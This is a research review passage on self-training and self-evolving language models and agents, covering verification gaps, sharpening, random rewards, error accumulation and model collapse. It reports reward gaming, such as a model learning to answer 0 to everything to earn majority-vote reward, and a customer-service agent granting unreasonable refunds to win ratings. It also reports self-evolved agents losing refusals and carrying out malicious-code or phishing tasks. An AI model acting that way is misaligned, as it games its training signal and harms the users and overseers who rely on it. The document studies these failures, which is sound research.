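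Revision has a similar threshold. In another sample of 100 puzzles, one round of revision by the 4B model fixed 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 correct ones. The 1B model spoiled about as many solutions as it fixed.

Gains were much smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B using its own judgments of solutions to 20,000 reasoning prompts, including proofs and science questions. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on a test of word problems with tables, but barely changed on GSM8K. Doubling the training data added little and lowered some scores.

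### One attempt or thirty-two

A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it used to get right only sometimes. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 10% of its attempts. Its pass@32, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, is 1 − 0.9³², or 96.6%. If training raises the success rate to 50%, pass@1 rises by 40 points, but pass@32 can rise by at most 3.4. A large rise in pass@32 is possible only if the model starts solving puzzles that it almost never solved before.

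Over three rounds of self-training, Gemma 3 4B's pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 went from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH500, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

The puzzles are a weak test of this because many can be solved by guessing. Tossing a coin for every identity would give a pass@32 of about 60% on the same mix of puzzle sizes, because 32 guesses nearly always solve a puzzle with only four or eight possible answers. If training taught the model to reason through a puzzle that it used to solve by luck, pass@32 would not show it. Guessing is less of a problem on MATH500, but the model's initial score there was so high that it had little room to improve.

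### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, offer a way to measure in advance how much a model could gain from its own verdicts. If J is average accuracy, f the generator and g the verifier, the generation–verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

In self-improvement, the same model serves as the generator f and the verifier g. Suppose it answers one question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, which leaves 32 right and 18 wrong. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 64%, up from 40%, so the gap is 24 points. Training can then teach the model to answer as well as its filtered output. If the verifier accepted half of each kind, 20 right and 30 wrong answers would remain. Accuracy would still be 40%, so the gap would be zero. Song and colleagues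 also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the distance to a perfect score. In the first case, that is 24/60, or 0.4.

The definition helps explain why an accurate verifier may help little. On a sample of MATH problems, Gemma 3 4B correctly judged 81% to 89% of solutions, far more than on the puzzles, yet its MATH500 score rose by only 1.6 points. The model already solved about three-quarters of such problems, so accepting every solution would have been nearly as accurate.

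Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question from models of several families. The smallest models had almost no positive gap in mathematics. With the more stable verification methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. A stronger verifier widened the gap, and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

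The gap was largest on Sudoku. Qwen2-72B was right 8.8% of the time on four-by-four puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised accuracy to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing, even though checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers in its rows, columns and boxes.

On trivia questions, where a model can check an answer only if it has already learned the fact, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen2 model, including the largest, which answered 41% of the questions correctly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found an exception when they trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, and when they later trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state it sooner than the ability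 to confirm it. Self-training might therefore recover some half-learned facts. But the main tests gave the model the answer to check, whereas a model training on its own has to produce the right answer before it can confirm it.

The generation-verification gap also shrinks as the model trains on its own filtered answers. When Song and colleagues repeated this process on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, perhaps because the verifier rejected answers that were correct but rare.

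### Self-improvement as sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask where the improvement comes from if no information enters. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the response it rates most highly itself:

π̂(x) ≈ the response y with the highest r_self(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, π̂ is the sharpened model and r_self is a score derived from the original model, π. The simplest choice for r_self is log π(y | x), the log-probability of the whole response y.

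Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. It chooses the first with probability 0.6 and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, all wrong, so each of these complete responses has a probability of 0.2. It chooses the second with probability 0.4 and then always continues in the same, correct way. A program that takes the most likely option at each step picks the first beginning and is always wrong. Random sampling is right 40% of the time. The correct response is the most probable complete response, at 0.4, so a fully sharpened model would always give it.

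Huang and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where a model assigns the correct response the highest probability but cannot easily find it. Finding it means comparing complete responses, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. In the worst case the search is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance efficiently. Because scoring a given response takes little computation, a model can sample many responses, keep the one with the highest score and train on it, so that it no longer needs to search each time.

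Training can also sharpen a model partway. One of the methods that Huang and colleagues analyse leads to

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(r_self(y | x)/β)

where a smaller β means more sharpening. With log-probability as the score and β = 1, this squares each probability and rescales the results. In the example, the correct response gets 0.16/(0.16 + 3 × 0.04), so accuracy rises from 40% to 57%.

Sharpening has two limits. It makes the model worse when the most probable response is wrong, just as a majority vote does. The model must also give good responses enough probability for sampling to find them, a condition Huang and colleagues call coverage. If the right response has a probability of one in a thousand, 50 samples include it only about 5% of the time. In their theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can work without this condition, so sharpening can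 still find solutions that ordinary sampling would miss. In their experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat picking the most probable token at each step.

The generation–verification gap measures how much a model's own scores can improve its answers, and sharpening describes how training builds that improvement into the weights. Both theories predict the pattern Qi and colleagues saw, in which pass@1 rises, though more slowly after a few rounds, and pass@32 changes little.

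### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, the reward may not need to be informative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and decided each reward by a coin toss. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. The table shows the gain from each kind of reward.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
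|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the original model | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers only | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2, a model with public training data, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues link the difference to the way Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were uninformative. At those accuracies, a rise to 90% would add only about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, so the increased use of code probably explains less than half of the gain from random rewards.

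Rewards assigned by coin toss should favour right and wrong answers equally, and researchers disagree about why they have any lasting effect. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits the size of each update and, they argue, amplifies behaviour that was already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also gives clipping a role, but says it mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probabilities. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the effect to contamination, saying that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. In its tests on a new benchmark, only correct rewards helped consistently. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise found signs of memorised answers in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo.

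Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards produced gains on newly generated arithmetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more selective data. When both were trained on the same responses from the later checkpoint, with the same random rewards, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7.

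In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction seems to prompt a way of working that random updates can reinforce by chance. Picking out the best runs requires the true answers, so these results overstate what a closed loop could do.

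A higher score after self-training is therefore weak evidence that the model's own reward contained useful information, especially for Qwen models on well-known benchmarks. Shao and colleagues tested TTRL, the majority-vote method, on other model families and found that it often produced no gain. They also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's training data. Rewards based on true answers worked clearly better there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A convincing study of self-training would compare the model's own reward with a random one, use several model families and test on new problems.

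### Whether a closed loop can create knowledge

Self-training seems to help least with knowledge. Wang and colleagues' self-reviewing method, LANCE, raised Qwen2-7B's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, by only 0.60 points, compared with about 21 on the mathematics test GSM8K. The instruction-tuned version gained 1.48 points on MMLU and 3.72 on GSM8K. Mathematics scores also rose in German and French, although the training text was all in English, so the model had learned more than English phrases. Wang and colleagues conclude that without external supervision, self-made data can't add knowledge that the model lacks. The MMLU result is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since a small gain could also mean that the training data covered the wrong subjects.

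The general argument rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let W be a fact about the world, Z the model's weights, and Z′ the weights after the model has trained on its own output. If nothing else enters the loop, then

I(W; Z′) ≤ I(W; Z)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this reasoning to self-training. Everything the model writes comes from its current weights and random draws, and random draws reveal nothing about the world.

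Suppose a model's training data ended before a bridge was due to open, and the model gives even odds that it opened on time. The model could write a thousand news stories about the opening and train on the majority answer. It would become confident, but it would still have only a 50% chance of being right. The argument is correct for facts of this kind, and no better training method would change that.

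The argument proves much less about mathematics. Mao and colleagues point out that if a problem X has exactly one answer Y, then

H(Y | X) = 0

which means that no uncertainty about the answer remains once the problem is known. The statements in a knights-and-knaves puzzle already determine who is lying, yet Gemma 3 4B at first got 69% of the puzzles wrong. What it lacked was the ability to work out the answer, and the data-processing inequality puts no limit on improving that. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement, accepts the distinction: more computation can give better access to information, while new observations change the information itself.

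Games and proofs show how much a model can learn from information it already has. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but no one can work out that move just by reading them. AlphaZero learned to find strong moves by playing itself, without any new facts about the world. Similarly, a set of axioms determines which theorems follow from it, but a model may need a long search to find a proof. If it then trains on that proof, it can state the theorem immediately and use it to prove others, so it knows something new in the ordinary sense of the word.

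This reply shows that a closed loop can gain knowledge of this kind, but not that current ones do so reliably. A model that derives a false consequence and accepts it will train on the error. AlphaZero and a proof checker avoid this by using exact rules, which a model lacks when it judges its own reasoning. The flat pass@32 scores suggest that Gemma mostly became better at producing solutions it could already find. But Gemma is a small model and trained for only a few rounds, so its results don't establish a limit for larger models with longer searches.

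More rounds of self-training don't necessarily improve a model. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. The difference had shrunk to zero by the third round, so the system was producing little new material. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and began to decline in the ninth. The measure detects novelty rather than truth, so a system that kept producing new mistakes could also score well.

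### What a checker, an environment or new text adds

A checker can help a model without containing any fact that the model lacks. A Python interpreter, for example, applies without mistakes rules that the model has probably read about during pretraining. In a further set of runs, Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on the easiest puzzles using its own verdicts, then on puzzles with four or five people. Accuracy reached 44.8% when the second stage also used the model's own verdicts, and 53.3% when it used true verdicts, which was as high as when both stages used true verdicts. The model wrote every solution itself, so the only outside information was whether each one was right.

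The order mattered. Training on true verdicts in the first stage and the model's own verdicts in the second gave at most 48.0%, barely more than the first stage alone. In these runs, self-training worked well as preparation for external supervision but added little after it.

A checker also has to stay independent of the model. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes a judge whose assessments of the same outputs got worse when it trained on criteria it had inferred itself. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement roughly follows this order.

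An environment can provide facts that a model can't work out by reasoning alone. An agent can't deduce whether a company's server is working or what a supplier charges today, but it can send a request and read the reply. Each reply covers only what the agent asked about, so what the agent learns depends on what it tries.

New text can supply many facts at once, but the model still has to connect them with what it learned earlier. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models began to give the new answer but still confirmed the old one when asked to check it.

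## How errors accumulate over rounds of self-training

When a model learns a wrong answer in one round of self-training, it uses its altered weights to write and grade the material for the next round. If each round introduces two new errors and half of the existing errors survive into the next, the total settles at four. If each existing error instead produces 1.2 errors in the next round, the total passes 50 after ten rounds and keeps growing. The total stays bounded only if each error leads to fewer than one error in the next round on average.

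Errors can carry over through the labels a model trains on, the rare cases its own output leaves out, and the notes an agent keeps.

### Labels that get worse as questions get harder

In R-Zero, the solver trains on its own majority answers to the proposer's questions. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 of these questions after each of three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The accuracy of the majority answers fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%. A second check, with Gemini as the judge, found lower accuracy over four rounds: 71.0%, 56.2%, 48.8% and 42.2%. The judges can be wrong, so the exact levels are uncertain, but both checks show a steep decline.

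Harder questions explain at least part of the drop in label accuracy. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. The third-round solver got 50.5% of those harder questions right, so the solver was still improving while its labels got worse. Label accuracy also fell in *AERO* (2026), a system that also moves on to harder problems. By its fifth round, majority-vote labels were only 35% accurate.

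Labels can also improve from round to round. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts from some labelled problems and then has the model label a pool of unlabelled ones. The accuracy of those labels rose over three rounds, because a better model gives better answers to the same questions. A proposer rewarded for difficulty cancels this benefit by making the questions harder as the model improves.

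R-Zero's test scores also fell eventually, but Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels were the main cause. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Label accuracy fell at almost the same rate in all three, but test scores peaked after one round in the smallest model, two in the middle one and three in the largest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a smaller model may tolerate fewer wrong labels.

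Using separate copies of the model to write and solve the problems helped. When one copy did both, label accuracy dropped to 32.6% by the third round, and the average mathematics score peaked at 47.3% after the first round. With separate copies, the score peaked at 49.1% after the third. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### When the model learns to agree with itself

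A majority vote can fail even when people supply the questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition problems, using the majority answer from 32 responses as the label. On two sets, the model matched the best scores from training on true answers. When it trained on the third, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, its test accuracy on other competitions at first rose as quickly as with true answers, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

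The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel. All its responses gave the same answer, 0, so they all earned the full reward.

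Under this reward, a model that always answers 0 scores as well as one that is always right, and on hard problems, always answering 0 is easier to learn. This collapse is hard to reverse, because the model can't learn from the reward once every response earns the same one. For a single question, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote training ends with the model certain of its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

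Training on a small set of problems seems safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 AIME problems it would be tested on, it settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the training signal ran out before the model learned the shortcut, whereas a large dataset keeps producing new disagreements among the model's answers. This may be why TTRL, which also trains on its test questions, improved without collapsing.

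They tested three remedies on DAPO. Labelling 1% of the problems let them stop training at the peak, which was about 75% of the final performance reached with true answers. Taking all the labels from the original model and never updating them prevented the collapse and gave results comparable to updated votes. Training only on the easiest third of the problems worked for three full passes through the data and came close to the performance reached with true answers to the whole set. This last remedy needs no external labels, because the model's own level of agreement identified the easy problems well enough.

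Fixed labels succeeded even though a frozen copy of the model was easier to exploit than an updated one in the Intuitor experiments. That copy scored whatever text the model wrote, so adding an easy problem at the end could raise the reward. Stored labels prevent this because they accept only one answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes another approach, using rephrased versions of each question alongside the original. The accuracy of its votes stayed stable on three Qwen models, while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply.

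### Wrong labels that cancel out

Many wrong labels do little harm. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to training on questions in batches. Each update applies the sum of the weight changes from all the questions in a batch. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but by the paper's estimate the update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

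The effect of the errors depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction. If 100 wrong labels each push with a strength of 1 in unrelated directions, their combined strength is about √100, or 10. If they all push the same way, it is 100. Correct labels do share a direction, so their combined strength grows in proportion to the batch size B. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the size of the error relative to the correct signal is proportional to

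√(ε/B) for unrelated errors, and ε for errors with a shared direction

A larger batch therefore reduces the first kind of error but not the second.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the true rewards. Flipping 30% of them at random didn't change the direction of the update, although in theory it shrinks the update to 40% of its full strength. When they instead flipped 30% by a rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the update no longer pointed in its original direction. On the five models they measured, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the update from the true rewards, within the margin of error.

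That result describes one update at a time, and training on true answers still gave better results in the end. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when a model has a widespread misconception or sees the same questions so often that its errors on them add up. Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of an error shared across questions. Mistakes specific to single questions mostly cancel out, but a slight tendency towards one answer on all questions adds up within every batch and earns more reward as it spreads, which reinforces it further.

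This may also explain why stricter filtering helped so little in the knights-and-knaves experiments. Qi and colleagues found that requiring more of the model's verdicts to agree made its labels more accurate. But in the third round, requiring only a simple majority produced the best model, which scored 44.1%, compared with 40.4% when 70% had to agree. A stricter filter removes wrong labels that might have cancelled out anyway, and it also discards useful examples.

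### How rare cases disappear

A model can deteriorate even if none of its outputs is wrong. The best-known result on model collapse comes from *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). According to Chen and colleagues' summary, models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution and then degenerate.

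A bell curve shows how this happens. Start with a curve of mean μ and variance σ², draw n samples, and fit a new curve to them. Then draw the next n samples from the new curve, and so on. The fitted mean x̄ is the average of the samples, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from x̄. For any set of samples,

(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right equals σ² and the second equals σ²/n. The expected variance of the new curve is therefore

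σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

After t rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds. By then, values at least three of the original standard deviations from the centre of the curve have gone from one sample in 370 to about one in 1.4 million. Most runs keep less variance than the average, which is pulled up by a few runs that happen to widen, and the median run keeps about 13%.

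Text can lose rare cases in the same way. A word that occurs in one of every 1,000 documents has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500. If the word is absent, a new model trained only on that sample would have no examples of it to learn from, and neither would any model trained on that model's output.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the damage stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add the generated data to it. In the bell-curve example, suppose the first n samples are real and each later round adds n generated ones to the pool. Round k then contributes only 1/k of the pool, and the expected variance shrinks by a factor of

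1 − 1/(nk²)

instead of 1 − 1/n. With n = 100, about 98.4% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, and further rounds hardly change it because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

Keeping old data is much less effective against a steady bias. Suppose the mean of each generated batch is higher by b than the mean of the curve that produced it. If each batch replaces the last, the mean has drifted by 99b after 100 rounds. If the batches accumulate, it has drifted by b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 4.2b, and will keep drifting without limit, though more and more slowly. Accumulation also makes the training set 100 times larger by the hundredth round and preserves any mistakes in the original data.

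More recently, theorists have tried to work out how much outside information a system needs. In one account described by Chen and colleagues, collapse in language models, image generators and reinforcement learning is the same loss of entropy, a measure of variety. Adding real data, retrieving documents and rewarding varied output all restore some of it. Chen and colleagues also describe a stronger claim by Zenil, that a system degenerates if the share of outside information in its training tends to zero. In the accumulating pool above, the share of real data also tends to zero, yet the curve keeps almost all its width, so the claim must depend on how much each round overwrites the earlier ones. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

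These results may not apply directly to reinforcement learning, which does not fit the model to everything it writes. Shafayat and colleagues call this an open question. Accurate rewards don't guarantee stability. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Lin in which a model's coding accuracy rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although programs checked every answer. Self-play also loses variety in its own way. Dineen and colleagues found that the proposer's questions narrowed in R-Zero.

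### Notes that confirm themselves

An agent can carry an error forward without any change to its weights. Suppose an agent that prepares expense reports saves a note that a supplier's prices exclude tax, when they actually include it. In the next report, the agent adds tax, checks the total against the same note, finds that they match, and records that the note was helpful. After ten reports, the note has ten recorded successes, but every check assumed that the note was right. A harness that selects notes by their recorded successes will supply this one even more often. Comparing one report with the amount paid from the bank account would expose the mistake.

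Evidence for the full cycle is still limited. Ye and colleagues documented the first half, in the agent that kept reusing a rough travel-time estimate. But they gave the memory model the true result of every task, so the agent could not confirm its own estimate.

The Mirror Loop study comes closer to testing self-confirmation. As Chen and colleagues describe it, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly just reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round made the amount of new information rise again.

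Some wrong lessons are harmless or even useful. *MILES* (2026) built memories from GPT-4.1-mini's solutions when several of them agreed on an answer. Removing the memories based on wrong answers slightly lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, probably because the remaining ones covered fewer situations. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain a good method. Wrong lessons are most dangerous when later tasks depend on the wrong part and the agent's only check depends on it too.

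### Two safeguards for self-play

In self-play, one bad round can corrupt the next round's questions as well as its answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested two safeguards separately: a gate controlling which tasks enter the training set, and a reward tied to reality. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. When the gate was on, it admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The solver, the model in its predicting role, was rewarded either for matching the real output or for agreeing with its other attempts.

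They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid program returns exactly one whole number. Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71 | 61 |
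| On | Real output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Its own claimed output | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Its own claimed output | Real output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Its own claimed output | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

In this study, the gate mattered more than the reward. Chen and colleagues cite the study as showing that self-play collapses when either safeguard fails, but the gate prevented collapse with every reward tested. Without the gate, self-play in Python collapsed under every reward, because the proposer began to write programs whose output changed from one run to the next, which made even the real output a meaningless target. In the artificial language, which rules out such programs, a model trained without the gate stayed near its starting level when the reward was based on real output, but became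 much worse when it was rewarded for agreement.

A Python executor operates the gate, so the experiment supports only a limited kind of self-grading, in which the model judges its own answers while an outside program makes sure each question has an answer.

Pu and colleagues also let some of the invalid programs through the gate while the model graded itself. Final accuracy was 67.4% when none got through, 66.8% when 5% did, and 65.1% at 20%, but it fell to 0.4% at 40%. Errors can do less damage when the set of tasks is fixed. Plesner and colleagues (2026), whom Pu and colleagues cite, found that training with a verifier that was wrong up to 15% of the time kept most of the benefit of a perfect one. In self-play, bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next, so errors can lead to more errors.

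The threshold is probably less sharp than it appears from these figures. In another run, the team kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then opened a 5% leak. Accuracy ended at 48.1%, compared with 68.6% without the leak. The same leak did far less damage when it was there from the start. Such a large difference suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

Even with a strict gate, the model stopped improving once the solver had learned what it could from the old tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for the training set. Loosening the gate did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the system.

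## What happens to safety training as a model changes itself

A self-evolving model can lose some of its safety training while it improves at its tasks. After pretraining, developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests to write malware. If the model then trains itself on mathematics or code, its rewards depend only on those tasks, and nothing in the loop checks whether it would still refuse. Researchers therefore test safety separately, by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after self-evolution. They compare its refusal rate (the share of requests it declines) or its attack success rate (the share that produce the harmful result).

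*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied "misevolution", self-evolution that leads to unintended harmful behaviour without an attacker. The study looked for it in four parts of an agent that can change: its weights, memory, tools and workflow. The workflow is the order in which the harness calls the model and combines its answers.

### Self-training on harmless problems

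Shao and colleagues studied changes to the weights by comparing published self-trained models with the models they had started from. Four had been trained with Absolute Zero, the self-play method based on programming puzzles. All four gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests after self-training, although the puzzles contained nothing harmful. The researchers also repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe responses drifted downwards over the 200 steps.

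Absolute Zero provides weak evidence that self-training erodes safety training, because it starts from base models, which have had little safety training. A classifier labels each response as safe or unsafe, and a base model's response can be labeled safe because the model rambled or misunderstood the request. If self-training teaches the model to answer clearly, its safety score falls even though it never reliably refused harmful requests.

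The other self-trained models in the study started with more safety training. One method began with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, which became less safe on a test of 2,000 agent tasks. Another, SEAgent, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate a computer by practising on its own recent failures. After self-training, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

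*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) provides clearer measurements, because its three instruction-tuned models refused almost every harmful request at the start. Liu, Fu and Ho trained each model for 500 steps with Absolute Zero or with EVOL-RL, a self-training method for mathematics, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. With EVOL-RL, the refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3 4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma 2 2B, and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama 3.2 1B. Absolute Zero produced similar declines.

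The models' refusal rates fell 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to cause further losses, but the flattening curves don't support that prediction. The models are also very small, and a larger one may have more room to learn a new skill without disturbing an old one.

### Memories of harmless work

An agent can become less safe even if its weights never change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then added the strategies to its context and asked it to write 160 malicious programs. It refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% without the strategies, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused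 nor produced the harmful result.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on seven models with fixed weights. The agents collected memories only from harmless tasks, either browsing websites or doing simulated household chores. They stored these as notes, using Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank.

With Agent Workflow Memory, the attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and safety test. On BrowserART, a test of harmful browsing tasks, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o, and from 65% to 77% for Qwen3-8B. On the web tasks of Agent-SafetyBench, the rate rose less, by 2 to 7 points. With ReasoningBank, which adds memories as the agent works, most of the rise came early, and no model returned to its starting level.

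Longer contexts can make a model less reliable in general, so as a control, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with an equal length of extra descriptive detail in the agent's instructions. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, averaged across the five models in this comparison.

| Context | BrowserART | SafeAgentBench (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No memories | 41.2 | 23.3 |
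| Memories from harmless tasks | 53.4 | 29.9 |
| Longer instructions, no memories | 42.6 | 22.7 |

Length alone had almost no effect, so something about the memories made the agents less safe. In a separate test with GPT-4o, retrieving more memories for each task also produced more unsafe behaviour.

The researchers then read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response unsafe, and sorted them by cause. Some memories described an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. Others contained only routine steps, such as opening a container and placing something inside. A third group only showed the agent how to format its output, which let it complete a task that formatting errors had previously blocked. This group made up 0% to 17% of the cases on BrowserART, depending on the model, and 18% to 39% on the household test. In those cases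 the agent had become more competent rather than less cautious, so the rise in attack success overstates the damage to its safety training.

### The refund at round 60

An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memories. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed the agent's earlier actions and the feedback on them, and ended with a new request. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. The models gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average with these histories in context, and in none without them. The result shows that models will copy a bad shortcut, but because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, it doesn't show how often an agent would collect such a history on its own.

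In a longer simulation, the history built up by itself. A customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

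Each check used only ten test requests, so one answer changes the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, and the exact size of the jump is uncertain. The logs still show a plausible cause, and a safety test at round 50 would have given no warning. The ratings came from outside the agent, so this was not a closed loop, but they measured customer satisfaction without accounting for whether the company should have paid.

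### Reused tools and optimised workflows

To test the tools that agents write, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, for example one that unpacks a file archive. The second task put the tool in a riskier setting. An archive can contain a file whose name points outside the chosen folder, so a tool that doesn't check file names could overwrite part of the operating system.

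Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the tool had a security flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge, but it did better than the next-best models by only one case.

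The experiment has no comparison group of agents that wrote new code for every task. Language models often write insecure code even without reusing tools, so the 65.5% figure doesn't measure how much harm came from keeping and reusing them. A related test hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't fit the definition of misevolution because the attack comes from outside.

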